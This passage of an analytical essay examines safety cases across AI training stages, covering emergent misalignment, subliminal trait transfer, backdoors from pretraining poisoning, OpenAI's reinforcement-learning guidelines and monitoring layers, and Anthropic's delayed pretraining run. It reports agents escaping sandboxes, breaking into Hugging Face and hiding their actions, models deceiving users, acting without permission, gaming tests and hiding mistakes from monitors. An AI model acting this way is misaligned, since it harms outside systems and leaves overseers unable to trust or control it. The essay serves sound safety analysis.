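Someone who evaluates only the finished model has no reason to ask it about fishing trips. To choose the right cues, evaluators need to know what the earlier teams trained on, and some of those teams may not know that their data contained anything bad. The failed interface assumption is that a model that passes standard tests will also behave well in situations that resemble its earlier training data.

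Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction that described it as a malicious assistant. When tested without that instruction, the model behaved much better, but harmless instructions to be honest or truth-seeking could bring the misbehaviour back. Those harmless instructions did not cause misbehaviour in models that had not learned from the insecure code.

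These results may overstate the problem for Anthropic's use of the technique, because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, repeating the inoculation instruction word for word produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem further but did not eliminate it. None of these tests used reinforcement learning.

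### How common emergent misalignment is

Replications with open models suggest that emergent misalignment is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only two of 12 models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson's 2025 study of open models found misalignment rates well under 1%.

The positive results in the 12-model study came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the correlation between model size and severity was 0.67. Twelve models are too few to establish a size threshold, but failed replications on small models are still weak evidence that a frontier developer's model would not show the effect.

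The same study found two ways to reduce the misalignment during fine-tuning. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. For commercial models whose intermediate versions outsiders cannot inspect, a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. A fine-tuning team could adopt either measure on its own. It would also need to repeat its tests with cues from its own training data, since the standard questions missed so much misalignment in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

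These rates are hard to compare across studies because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out, they depend on the test questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. The paper measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 data sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A gate that admits any model below a single misalignment score could therefore admit a model with the specific fault that matters for the next stage.

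Measurements taken before a training stage may give some warning of its effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity while the models read test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity could help predict how well aligned the models' answers would be after the fine-tuning. If the method becomes reliable, the team handing over a model could report how vulnerable it is to later training as well as how it behaves now.

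*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning, can also become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning without losing much general ability. A reinforcement-learning team might choose a reward model because it scores well on a general benchmark and assume that it will also grade fairly on new kinds of task. If that reward model were misaligned, the team would be training other models on its bad judgements.

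### Traits hidden in harmless data

A careful reader could have found the problems above in the training data or the reward model's judgements, but not the one that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. They called it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and the student often acquires the trait. Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

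van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told each teacher which animal, actor or politician it loved, had it continue number sequences, and trained a student on 10,000 of the results. For comparison, they trained other students on numbers from a teacher with no assigned preference. In one case, the Alibaba model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that loved him, compared with 0.06% after training on the neutral teacher's numbers.

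Qwen also refused less often to name a favourite politician after training on numbers from teachers that had one. It had refused 20–25% of the time both before the training and after training on the neutral numbers. The number sequences contained nothing about refusals, so a team that measured the refusal rate before this step would have had no obvious reason to measure it again.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the neutral teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more sophisticated classifier might do better, but a person reading the numbers would almost certainly see no difference.

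In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student generally acquired the teacher's trait only when both came from the same base model. The same file of numbers can therefore change one student but not another, so even a perfect description of the numbers would not be enough to show whether they are safe to train on. A component-wise case for the data could correctly claim that the data contain no reference to the trait, but it could not conclude that training on them is harmless. That conclusion depends on the interface assumption that data with harmless content have harmless effects on any model, which fails here. A contract between the data team and the training team could deal with part of this problem by recording which model generated the data, that model's traits, and its base model.

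A shared base model may not always be necessary for passing on traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which researchers used ordinary text to pass traits between models with different architectures. They suggest that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to do this partly because they used numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also reports new experiments in which students became the teachers of further students. When the first student acquired the trait, the trait faded only slowly over the following generations.

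Ordinary text can also pass on a trait while keeping its intended meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teachers paraphrased existing text, and heavy filtering removed references to the animals the teachers liked. Transmission was strong for two of the five animals, weak for two and insignificant for one. The filters may have missed slight differences in meaning.

Some models seem almost unaffected. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect in the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, and nobody knows why. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in Llama 3.1 either. Their paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits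 how complex it can be. In Qwen and Google's Gemma, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended heavily on the instructions that accompanied the questions. A Qwen student trained under its default instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

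If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning poses little risk to a developer that trains all the weights at every stage. However, their evidence comes from small open models, and Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4.1, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extended the effect to eight new tasks. The paper's method, STIFLE, identified and prevented the transfer without hurting performance on those tasks. If STIFLE also works on traits more serious than a favourite animal, it would be another fix within a single stage.

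### The order of safety and capability training

Order can also matter when each stage succeeds at its own task. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-instruct that other researchers had trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. The DirectRefusal set of responses had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain set had long reasoning before each answer. The researchers measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

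| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training undid much of the model's earlier safety training. Further safety training with DirectRefusal restored the model's safety but left it worse at reasoning than it had been at the start. DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning may have taught the model to stop thinking early. These results contradict the interface assumptions that safety measured before reasoning training still holds afterwards and that safety training does not affect capability. The second assumption would matter in Anthropic's plan to use a model as a monitor, because a monitor that had lost reasoning ability could miss attacks.

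Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when the stages follow one another. In their results, the size of the trade-off depends on the model and the data. Training on SafeChain lowered a second reasoning model's science test score by only one percentage point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose slightly. The measure of harm was broad and included a request for a Spanish swear word, so a rate of 60.4% does not mean that the model would help with most dangerous requests.

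In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab observed that a model tends to lose its safety training when it is later trained on complex tasks. So the lab started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images, trained general capability first, and then trained safety, values and general capability together. The average score on four safety tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, and scores on seven general tests improved by an average of 13.45%.

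These final scores are evidence against the claim that making a model safer must make it less capable. We can't tell from them how much the order of training contributed, because the developers also built new graders and training methods. The interface assumption here is that safety training survives later capability training. Shanghai AI Lab avoids relying on this assumption by combining safety and capability in one stage, so there is no separate safety stage for a component-wise case to cover.

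Safety training does sometimes survive. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness with agents that had only one kind of training. It defines the persistence of safety as

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A persistence of 0 means that the helpfulness training erased the whole benefit of the safety training, and 1 means that it erased none. For example, if the three safety scores were 74, 50 and 80, persistence would be (74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.8. Safety gains largely persisted in every model tested. In the opposite order, the result was close to that of safety training alone, so little effect of the earlier helpfulness training remained. A developer relying on persistence would have to measure it for each pair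 of stages, because reasoning training had the opposite effect in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

### When early training persists

Persistence is useful when the early training was good, but it can also preserve dangerous behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early demonstration of this danger, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. One objection was that they had planted the behaviour by fine-tuning finished models, whereas an attacker might only be able to tamper with pretraining data.

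*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether hidden behaviour learned from poisoned pretraining text survives later training, using models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small amount of poisoned text produced behaviour that survived clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Without the trigger, the models almost never showed the behaviour, and they scored as well as clean models on standard capability tests. Another way of poisoning the data had a much weaker effect. The results contradict the assumption that clean post-training and good test scores can make up for unchecked pretraining data, at least in models of this size.

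The effects of good early training can also persist. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI still behaved better after post-training, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood a good deal of fine-tuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined how far developers can rely on such effects, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. Midtraining here means continuing pretraining on documents about how an AI should behave, before post-training.

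In one test, the post-training examples were consistent with two motives, and the earlier documents could influence which one the model adopted, but only in simple versions of the test. In another, the researchers gave examples of only some of the rules they wanted the model to follow. The model learned a rule robustly only if either the midtraining or the post-training data included examples of it. A midtraining team therefore cannot promise that the model will robustly learn a written rule unless somebody has agreed to supply examples of it.

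## OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement learning is the stage where an AI developer has come closest to requiring a safety case. OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 28 September 2026, after its agents attacked another company and it paused training twice.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

During a test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. More than 30 hours later, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions.

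In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately stopped all work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have "Critical" hacking ability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at that level during development too.

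On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It had used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with its own attacks and extend its monitoring. It kept the largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. According to *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post, the company restarted that run on 28 August.

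Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on reinforcement learning and internal deployment, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other uses of models with tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so separate safety cases for reinforcement learning and internal deployment could both have been sound without covering them.

### Keeping misbehaviour out of the training

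The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They do not cover pretraining either. A team must document its safety argument before starting or continuing a run. The technical part of the argument covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The alignment training requirement supports the claim that the run will not teach the model to misbehave. The team uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for flawed tasks, such as a programming exercise that a model can pass without solving the problem. It then repairs the tasks and adjusts the graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. This requirement has some experimental support, since MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that preventing a model from cheating in training also prevented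 wider misbehaviour.

Because no review of the tasks is certain to find every flaw, the team also has to test the model's alignment, including under worst-case conditions, and track meta-gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. OpenAI wants specific thresholds at which meta-gaming would block the run. Such thresholds are hard to interpret, because a model that often mentions being tested may only be more perceptive than its predecessor, and one that never mentions it may have noticed without writing it down.

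OpenAI also wants to stop automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning. If a grader rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to leave out its plans to cheat, and monitors would lose their best source of warning. The rule protects an interface assumption of the later case for internal deployment, though perhaps not fully, because the drift penalty that Golechha and colleagues varied can also make cheating harder to spot in the reasoning.

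### Testing the containment

Containment supports the claim that no model in training can reach systems outside its environment. OpenAI wants teams to repeatedly attack the sandbox, the research infrastructure around it and every service the model could access, including a stored copy of web pages. They should use checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from frontier training runs to do this.

The checkpoints matter because a failed escape is evidence only about attackers of similar ability. This year's model might escape containment that held last year's, and a model near the end of a run might escape containment that held it halfway through. The argument for containment therefore needs a margin for improvement in the model's abilities, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a released model. Asking a capable checkpoint to break out is also risky, and OpenAI requires a safety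 analysis first.

The guidelines also require tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. Investigators need these records to find out what happened in an escape, although the records do not prevent one. A capable agent might edit the records of its own actions if they were not tamper-proof. The Indian Express gives the example of storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

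### Watching the run

Monitoring has to catch what the other safeguards let through. OpenAI asks for high recall, meaning that monitors should catch nearly all misaligned actions of known types. High recall tends to bring false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which ten are misaligned. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other actions will raise about 1,000 false alarms, far too many for staff to investigate during a run.

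OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When they find something suspicious, larger models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can then read the entire transcript before deciding whether to call a person. Each layer removes false alarms but can also dismiss a real alarm, so a safety case would need the recall of the whole system as well as that of the first classifiers.

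Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, but a person who acknowledges the alert and misjudges it can still let the run continue.

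Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two pieces of evidence suggesting that the monitoring works. In one test, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, and the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. If staff had then taken half an hour to decide, they could still have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI designed the new system after studying this incident, so the replay was a fairly easy test.

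The other piece of evidence is better because OpenAI did not choose it. When containment failed in September and a model in training got onto the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, while the run was still under way, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This one success does not show how often the monitors catch escapes, since OpenAI would not necessarily know about one they had missed.

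The best-supported date for the escape is 20 September, which the Press Trust of India takes from OpenAI's own report. Business Today gives only the month. Much of the disagreement between reports is about when OpenAI announced a pause in training. IT之家 reported on 29 September that OpenAI had announced it earlier that day, and linked it to agents that had gained access to sensitive areas. A Wall Street Journal article, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, put the announcement in the previous week and linked it to an agent that had queried a public chatbot.

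### Who can stop a run

The colleague who writes the dissent has to look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. This is a sensible precaution against the habit Haddon-Cave described, of starting with "the system is safe" and arguing towards it. Its value depends on how much time and access the dissenter gets.

The case then goes to the senior leaders who hold the vetoes: the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 卜. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to take the case seriously, but also to play down incidents. OpenAI partly offsets this by opening the cases to internal oversight bodies and giving auditors enough access to check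 the claims in them.

If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case for an approved run, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run. Staff would need to know which runs rely on the flawed component, and they can look this up easily if each safety case lists its assumptions. Kelly wanted the same advantage from written interfaces between modules.

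After a serious incident, researchers have to look for its cause in the training. They can use ablation (repeating part of the training without one ingredient) or resampling (running the model many times from the same point to see how often it misbehaves). During the investigation, employees can request the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI also says it will notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings, along with a postmortem and the changes it has made.

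One rule concerns the connection between stages. IT之家 reports that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's attempts, so that the developer can undo the effects. Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning show why reading the data would not be enough.

The guidelines also require a complete account of residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because a team can describe how its sandbox might fail but knows much less about how a more capable model might misbehave. Similarly, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because new levels of AI capability bring new complexity, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of cases in aviation or nuclear power. The company described the guidelines as early thinking and said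 it was still working on a framework to codify them.

### From containment towards alignment

In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also explained that it manages risk during research, internal deployment and external deployment with four layers of protection at every stage: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another may still prevent or detect the harm, although layers that share a weakness can fail together.

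During research, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains frontier models inside virtual machines on a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test this isolation by trying to get out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. Once employees or customers use a model for practical work, it needs access to files and online services, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

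| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on more heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The systems employees use for practical work | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring of all uses that involve tools |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

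This division of labour is reasonable, but it demands a lot of the review between research and internal deployment, when the company removes some of the protection that made uncertain alignment acceptable. The company needs evidence that the model will behave well with real access, but most of its evidence comes from an environment without it. A model that behaves well in a sealed sandbox may have had few opportunities to misbehave, or may have recognised that it was in a sandbox. OpenAI's long-horizon model had already failed in internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not detected.

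The reviewers are supposed to ask whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. This is better than judging each layer separately, because a weakness in alignment might be tolerable only behind a strong sandbox. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may review the decision and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. This wording does not specify how often either body will examine a case.

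### GPT-6.1 Astra and its base model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, around when it published the guidelines. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes. The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not one of those whose training had been paused.

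Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet safety standards. On either account, the tests before release worked, but only after OpenAI had paid for the training. In August, the company had said it was training models to be more honest about their actions, yet GPT-6.1 Astra got worse in this respect, among others. It isn't clear how much of the model's training took place after that change.

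OpenAI hoped to start again from the same base model, with new reinforcement learning. This is the kind of reuse that makes component-wise cases attractive, because the company would not have to pay for pretraining again or repeat the arguments about it. A safety case for the new run would need claims like these:

| Claim | Whether the earlier evidence still supports it |
|---|---|
| The pretraining data did not contain certain hazardous material. | Yes. New reinforcement learning does not change what the base model read in pretraining. |
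| The base model scores below a stated level on a test of dangerous knowledge. | Yes, if the test is still a good one. It does not cover the model that the new run will produce. |
| Nobody has stolen the base model's weights. | Only up to the last check. The weights have now existed for longer, so thieves have had more time. |
| The base model has no strong tendency to deceive. | Doubtful, until OpenAI knows where GPT-6.1 Astra's deception came from. |
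| The tasks and graders do not reward deception. | No. The team has to review the new ones, and find out whether the old ones were at fault. |
| The sandbox will hold. | Partly. Earlier attacks on it still count, but the team must repeat them with checkpoints from the new run. |
| The monitors will catch misaligned actions. | Partly. Training changes the internal activity that the classifiers read, so the team has to measure recall again. |

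The fourth row is the most difficult. Reinforcement learning may have taught GPT-6.1 Astra to deceive, and a new run with better tasks could then avoid the problem. Alternatively, the base model may have been unusually easy to push toward deception, and the problem could then return in a new run. The root-cause experiments in the guidelines could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI could make several short runs from the same base model, changing the tasks or the graders each time. The base model would look fairly safe to reuse if deception appeared only with the old tasks, but it would be the more likely cause if deception appeared in nearly every run.

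The September guidelines make no one responsible for this claim about the base model. They require documentation for reinforcement learning but don't cover the stage that produces the base model. The team writing the new safety case therefore has to either establish the claim itself or leave it as an interface assumption.

The shelved model's output needs similar care, because developers commonly use one model to produce training data for the next. A model from the new run would share its base model with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Cloud and colleagues found that student models picked up hidden traits when they shared a base model with their teacher. If OpenAI trained the new model on the shelved model's answers, the new model could pick up some of the deception that led OpenAI to shelve the old one. This risk is a reason to exclude those answers, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI used them.

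Companies reuse safety documents for related models. OpenAI's *Safety* page, for example, lists a 26 October report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes that model's tests and safeguards. An addendum saves work when most of the earlier findings still apply, but after new reinforcement learning the developer has to show which ones do.

### What the safeguards cost

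OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Besides the two-week pause and the longer hold on the largest run, a significant amount of work on Astra was still waiting for secure environments in August. The company moved safety and alignment research first, because delaying it would also delay the evidence needed to resume training. The September incident led to a further halt of 11 days.

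Monitoring uses compute throughout a run. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, and said the figure varied a lot between kinds of work. A reinforcement-learning run uses compute both for inference, in which the model generates text and actions, and for updating the weights. If inference took 60% of a run's compute and OpenAI monitored all of it, monitoring would add about 12% to the run's compute. For a large run that would be expensive, but much less expensive than having to discard the model.

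A company that takes on these burdens alone may fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, describes a proposal that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not settle where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Until others accept such rules, senior leaders considering a veto will know that the company could lose its lead as a result.

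### Risks nobody listed and attempts that failed

thezvi welcomed the guidelines and thought that full adoption would put OpenAI miles ahead of existing practice. He doubted, though, that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is what he calls the enumeration pattern, in which a developer lists the risks it can think of and answers them one at a time. If a capable model does something that nobody listed, the safety case can be correct on every point and the run can still be dangerous.

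The guidelines partly answer this objection. A sandbox can contain an agent even if nobody anticipated why it would try to leave, and models used to attack the sandbox may find escape routes that no engineer would have listed. The dissenter can also add risks that the training team overlooked. But the guidelines require monitors to have high recall only for known types of misbehaviour, and the alignment tests cover only what someone thought to test. OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model moves towards release, so unlisted risks are likely to matter more at later stages.

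He also wanted an incident to count as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If a model tries to escape its sandbox 100 times and the sandbox stops 99 of those attempts, a record of successful escapes contains one incident, while a record of attempts contains 100. The number of escapes tells reviewers something about the sandbox, but they learn much more about the model from the number of attempts, which they need most when they are about to give the model wider access. This is the easiest of his objections to meet, since OpenAI already keeps the transcripts.

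OpenAI does not appear to have answered him directly. However, its disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published 12 days before the guidelines, is broad enough to include failed escape attempts. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the policy's definition of misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with the model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. They aim to do so within six business days if the case is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline, and The Korea Times reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been one.

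The first six reports included behaviour that did no obvious damage. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes one case, from the training of the GPT-5.6 models, in which several copies of a model inserted instructions into their task summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. OpenAI discovered this in July. The company cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. A training team can therefore use them to learn what to look for, but a safety case would need the rate, including failed attempts.

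Outside assessors may supply some of this evidence. In November, Apollo Research agreed to examine several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not *attempted* subversion during internal use, which is close to the standard thezvi asked for. thezvi reports that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi considers the arrangement a real improvement, but says it still falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

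His remaining complaint about the guidelines is that all three vetoes belong to senior managers, who work under similar pressures. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. The board committee oversight that OpenAI described in November partly addresses this, if the committee can stop a run and not just review the decision afterwards.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI could pay for it, but not if it might be unlimited. OpenAI's rule that a run needs a documented argument before it can start or continue follows the older industries' presumption that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise. How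 far the company has adopted that presumption will depend on whether its leaders stop a run when the argument is weak but nothing has gone wrong yet.

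## Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

OpenAI's guidelines do not cover pretraining, but Anthropic set a safety condition on that stage in the autumn of 2026. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January because it wanted stronger security and better alignment before it started.

Anthropic first disclosed the decision in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, which it filed on 26 October. Its chief executive gave more detail on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports about the two documents give different reasons for the delay.

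### What Anthropic postponed, and why

Drawing on the prospectus, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the relevant passage of the essay. Amodei writes that the delay is at least six weeks and gives two main reasons, the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment.

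The two accounts are compatible. Six weeks is more than a month, and Amodei writes that Anthropic originally decided to require a higher standard of both alignment and security than it had at the time. The prospectus lists the delay among its risk factors, which describe what could hurt the business, and stolen weights fit there more naturally than alignment does. The security reason is still better documented, since Anthropic gave it in both places and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

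NDTV's headline is misleading in one respect, because Anthropic had no pretraining run to halt on 26 October. It had planned to start the run in November. The same report describes four models that escaped their test environments and got into live computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. That pause was separate from the pretraining delay, and Amodei writes that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, led to the delay.

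Anthropic is using the delay to set up new computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). More than 100 technical employees are moving to safety work from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that normally advance capabilities (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

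Security is a good reason to delay the start of a run in particular because, as METR argued, thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist. Whether alignment is a good reason depends more on what Anthropic is changing. Mathur's report mentions better pretraining data. If that means filtering, the filter has to be ready before training on the text begins. If it means adding examples of well-behaved AI, Anthropic could have started on time and added them later, since Tice and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by adding them in the last 1% of training.

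WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay past January if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company does not appear to have published what would satisfy it. A safety case would have to state this, because a reviewer cannot check an argument without knowing what it is meant to show.

### The risk assessments

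Amodei wants a law that makes companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. Anthropic has started to assess the risks of its internal training and use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have published an assessment of the delayed run. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a complete safety case for any pretraining run.

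The closest published document is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly concerns Mythos 5 and another model the company calls Model 2. Its misalignment section is organised much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment.

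The third claim is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic gives four reasons, only some of which would be available to a team writing before pretraining.

| Anthropic's reason | How unlikely it makes the misalignment, in Anthropic's view | Whether a team could use it before pretraining a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Yes, if the new model will resemble them |
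| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely | Yes, on the same condition |
| The particular processes that trained these models | Somewhat unlikely | Only as a plan, which may change |
| An alignment assessment of the models themselves | Unlikely | No |

A team writing before the run would have no alignment assessment and only a plan for the training process, so it would find "very unlikely" hard to defend. The remaining reasons also overlap, since experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models missed nothing.

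Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, and the report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but its verdict is weak evidence about hidden misalignment, because a misaligned model would have a motive to approve. People from outside Anthropic have also begun to take part. Amodei writes that evaluators now work inside the company, and METR has examined internal data and interviewed staff.

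Anthropic still controls what it publishes, as Amodei conceded in September when he wrote of its reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they are good enough. He expects that a company could game the requirement fairly easily if it wanted to, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy.

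### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

A developer writing a safety case for release can test the model, but one writing a case before pretraining has to rely on other kinds of evidence, and these differ a good deal in the claims they can support.

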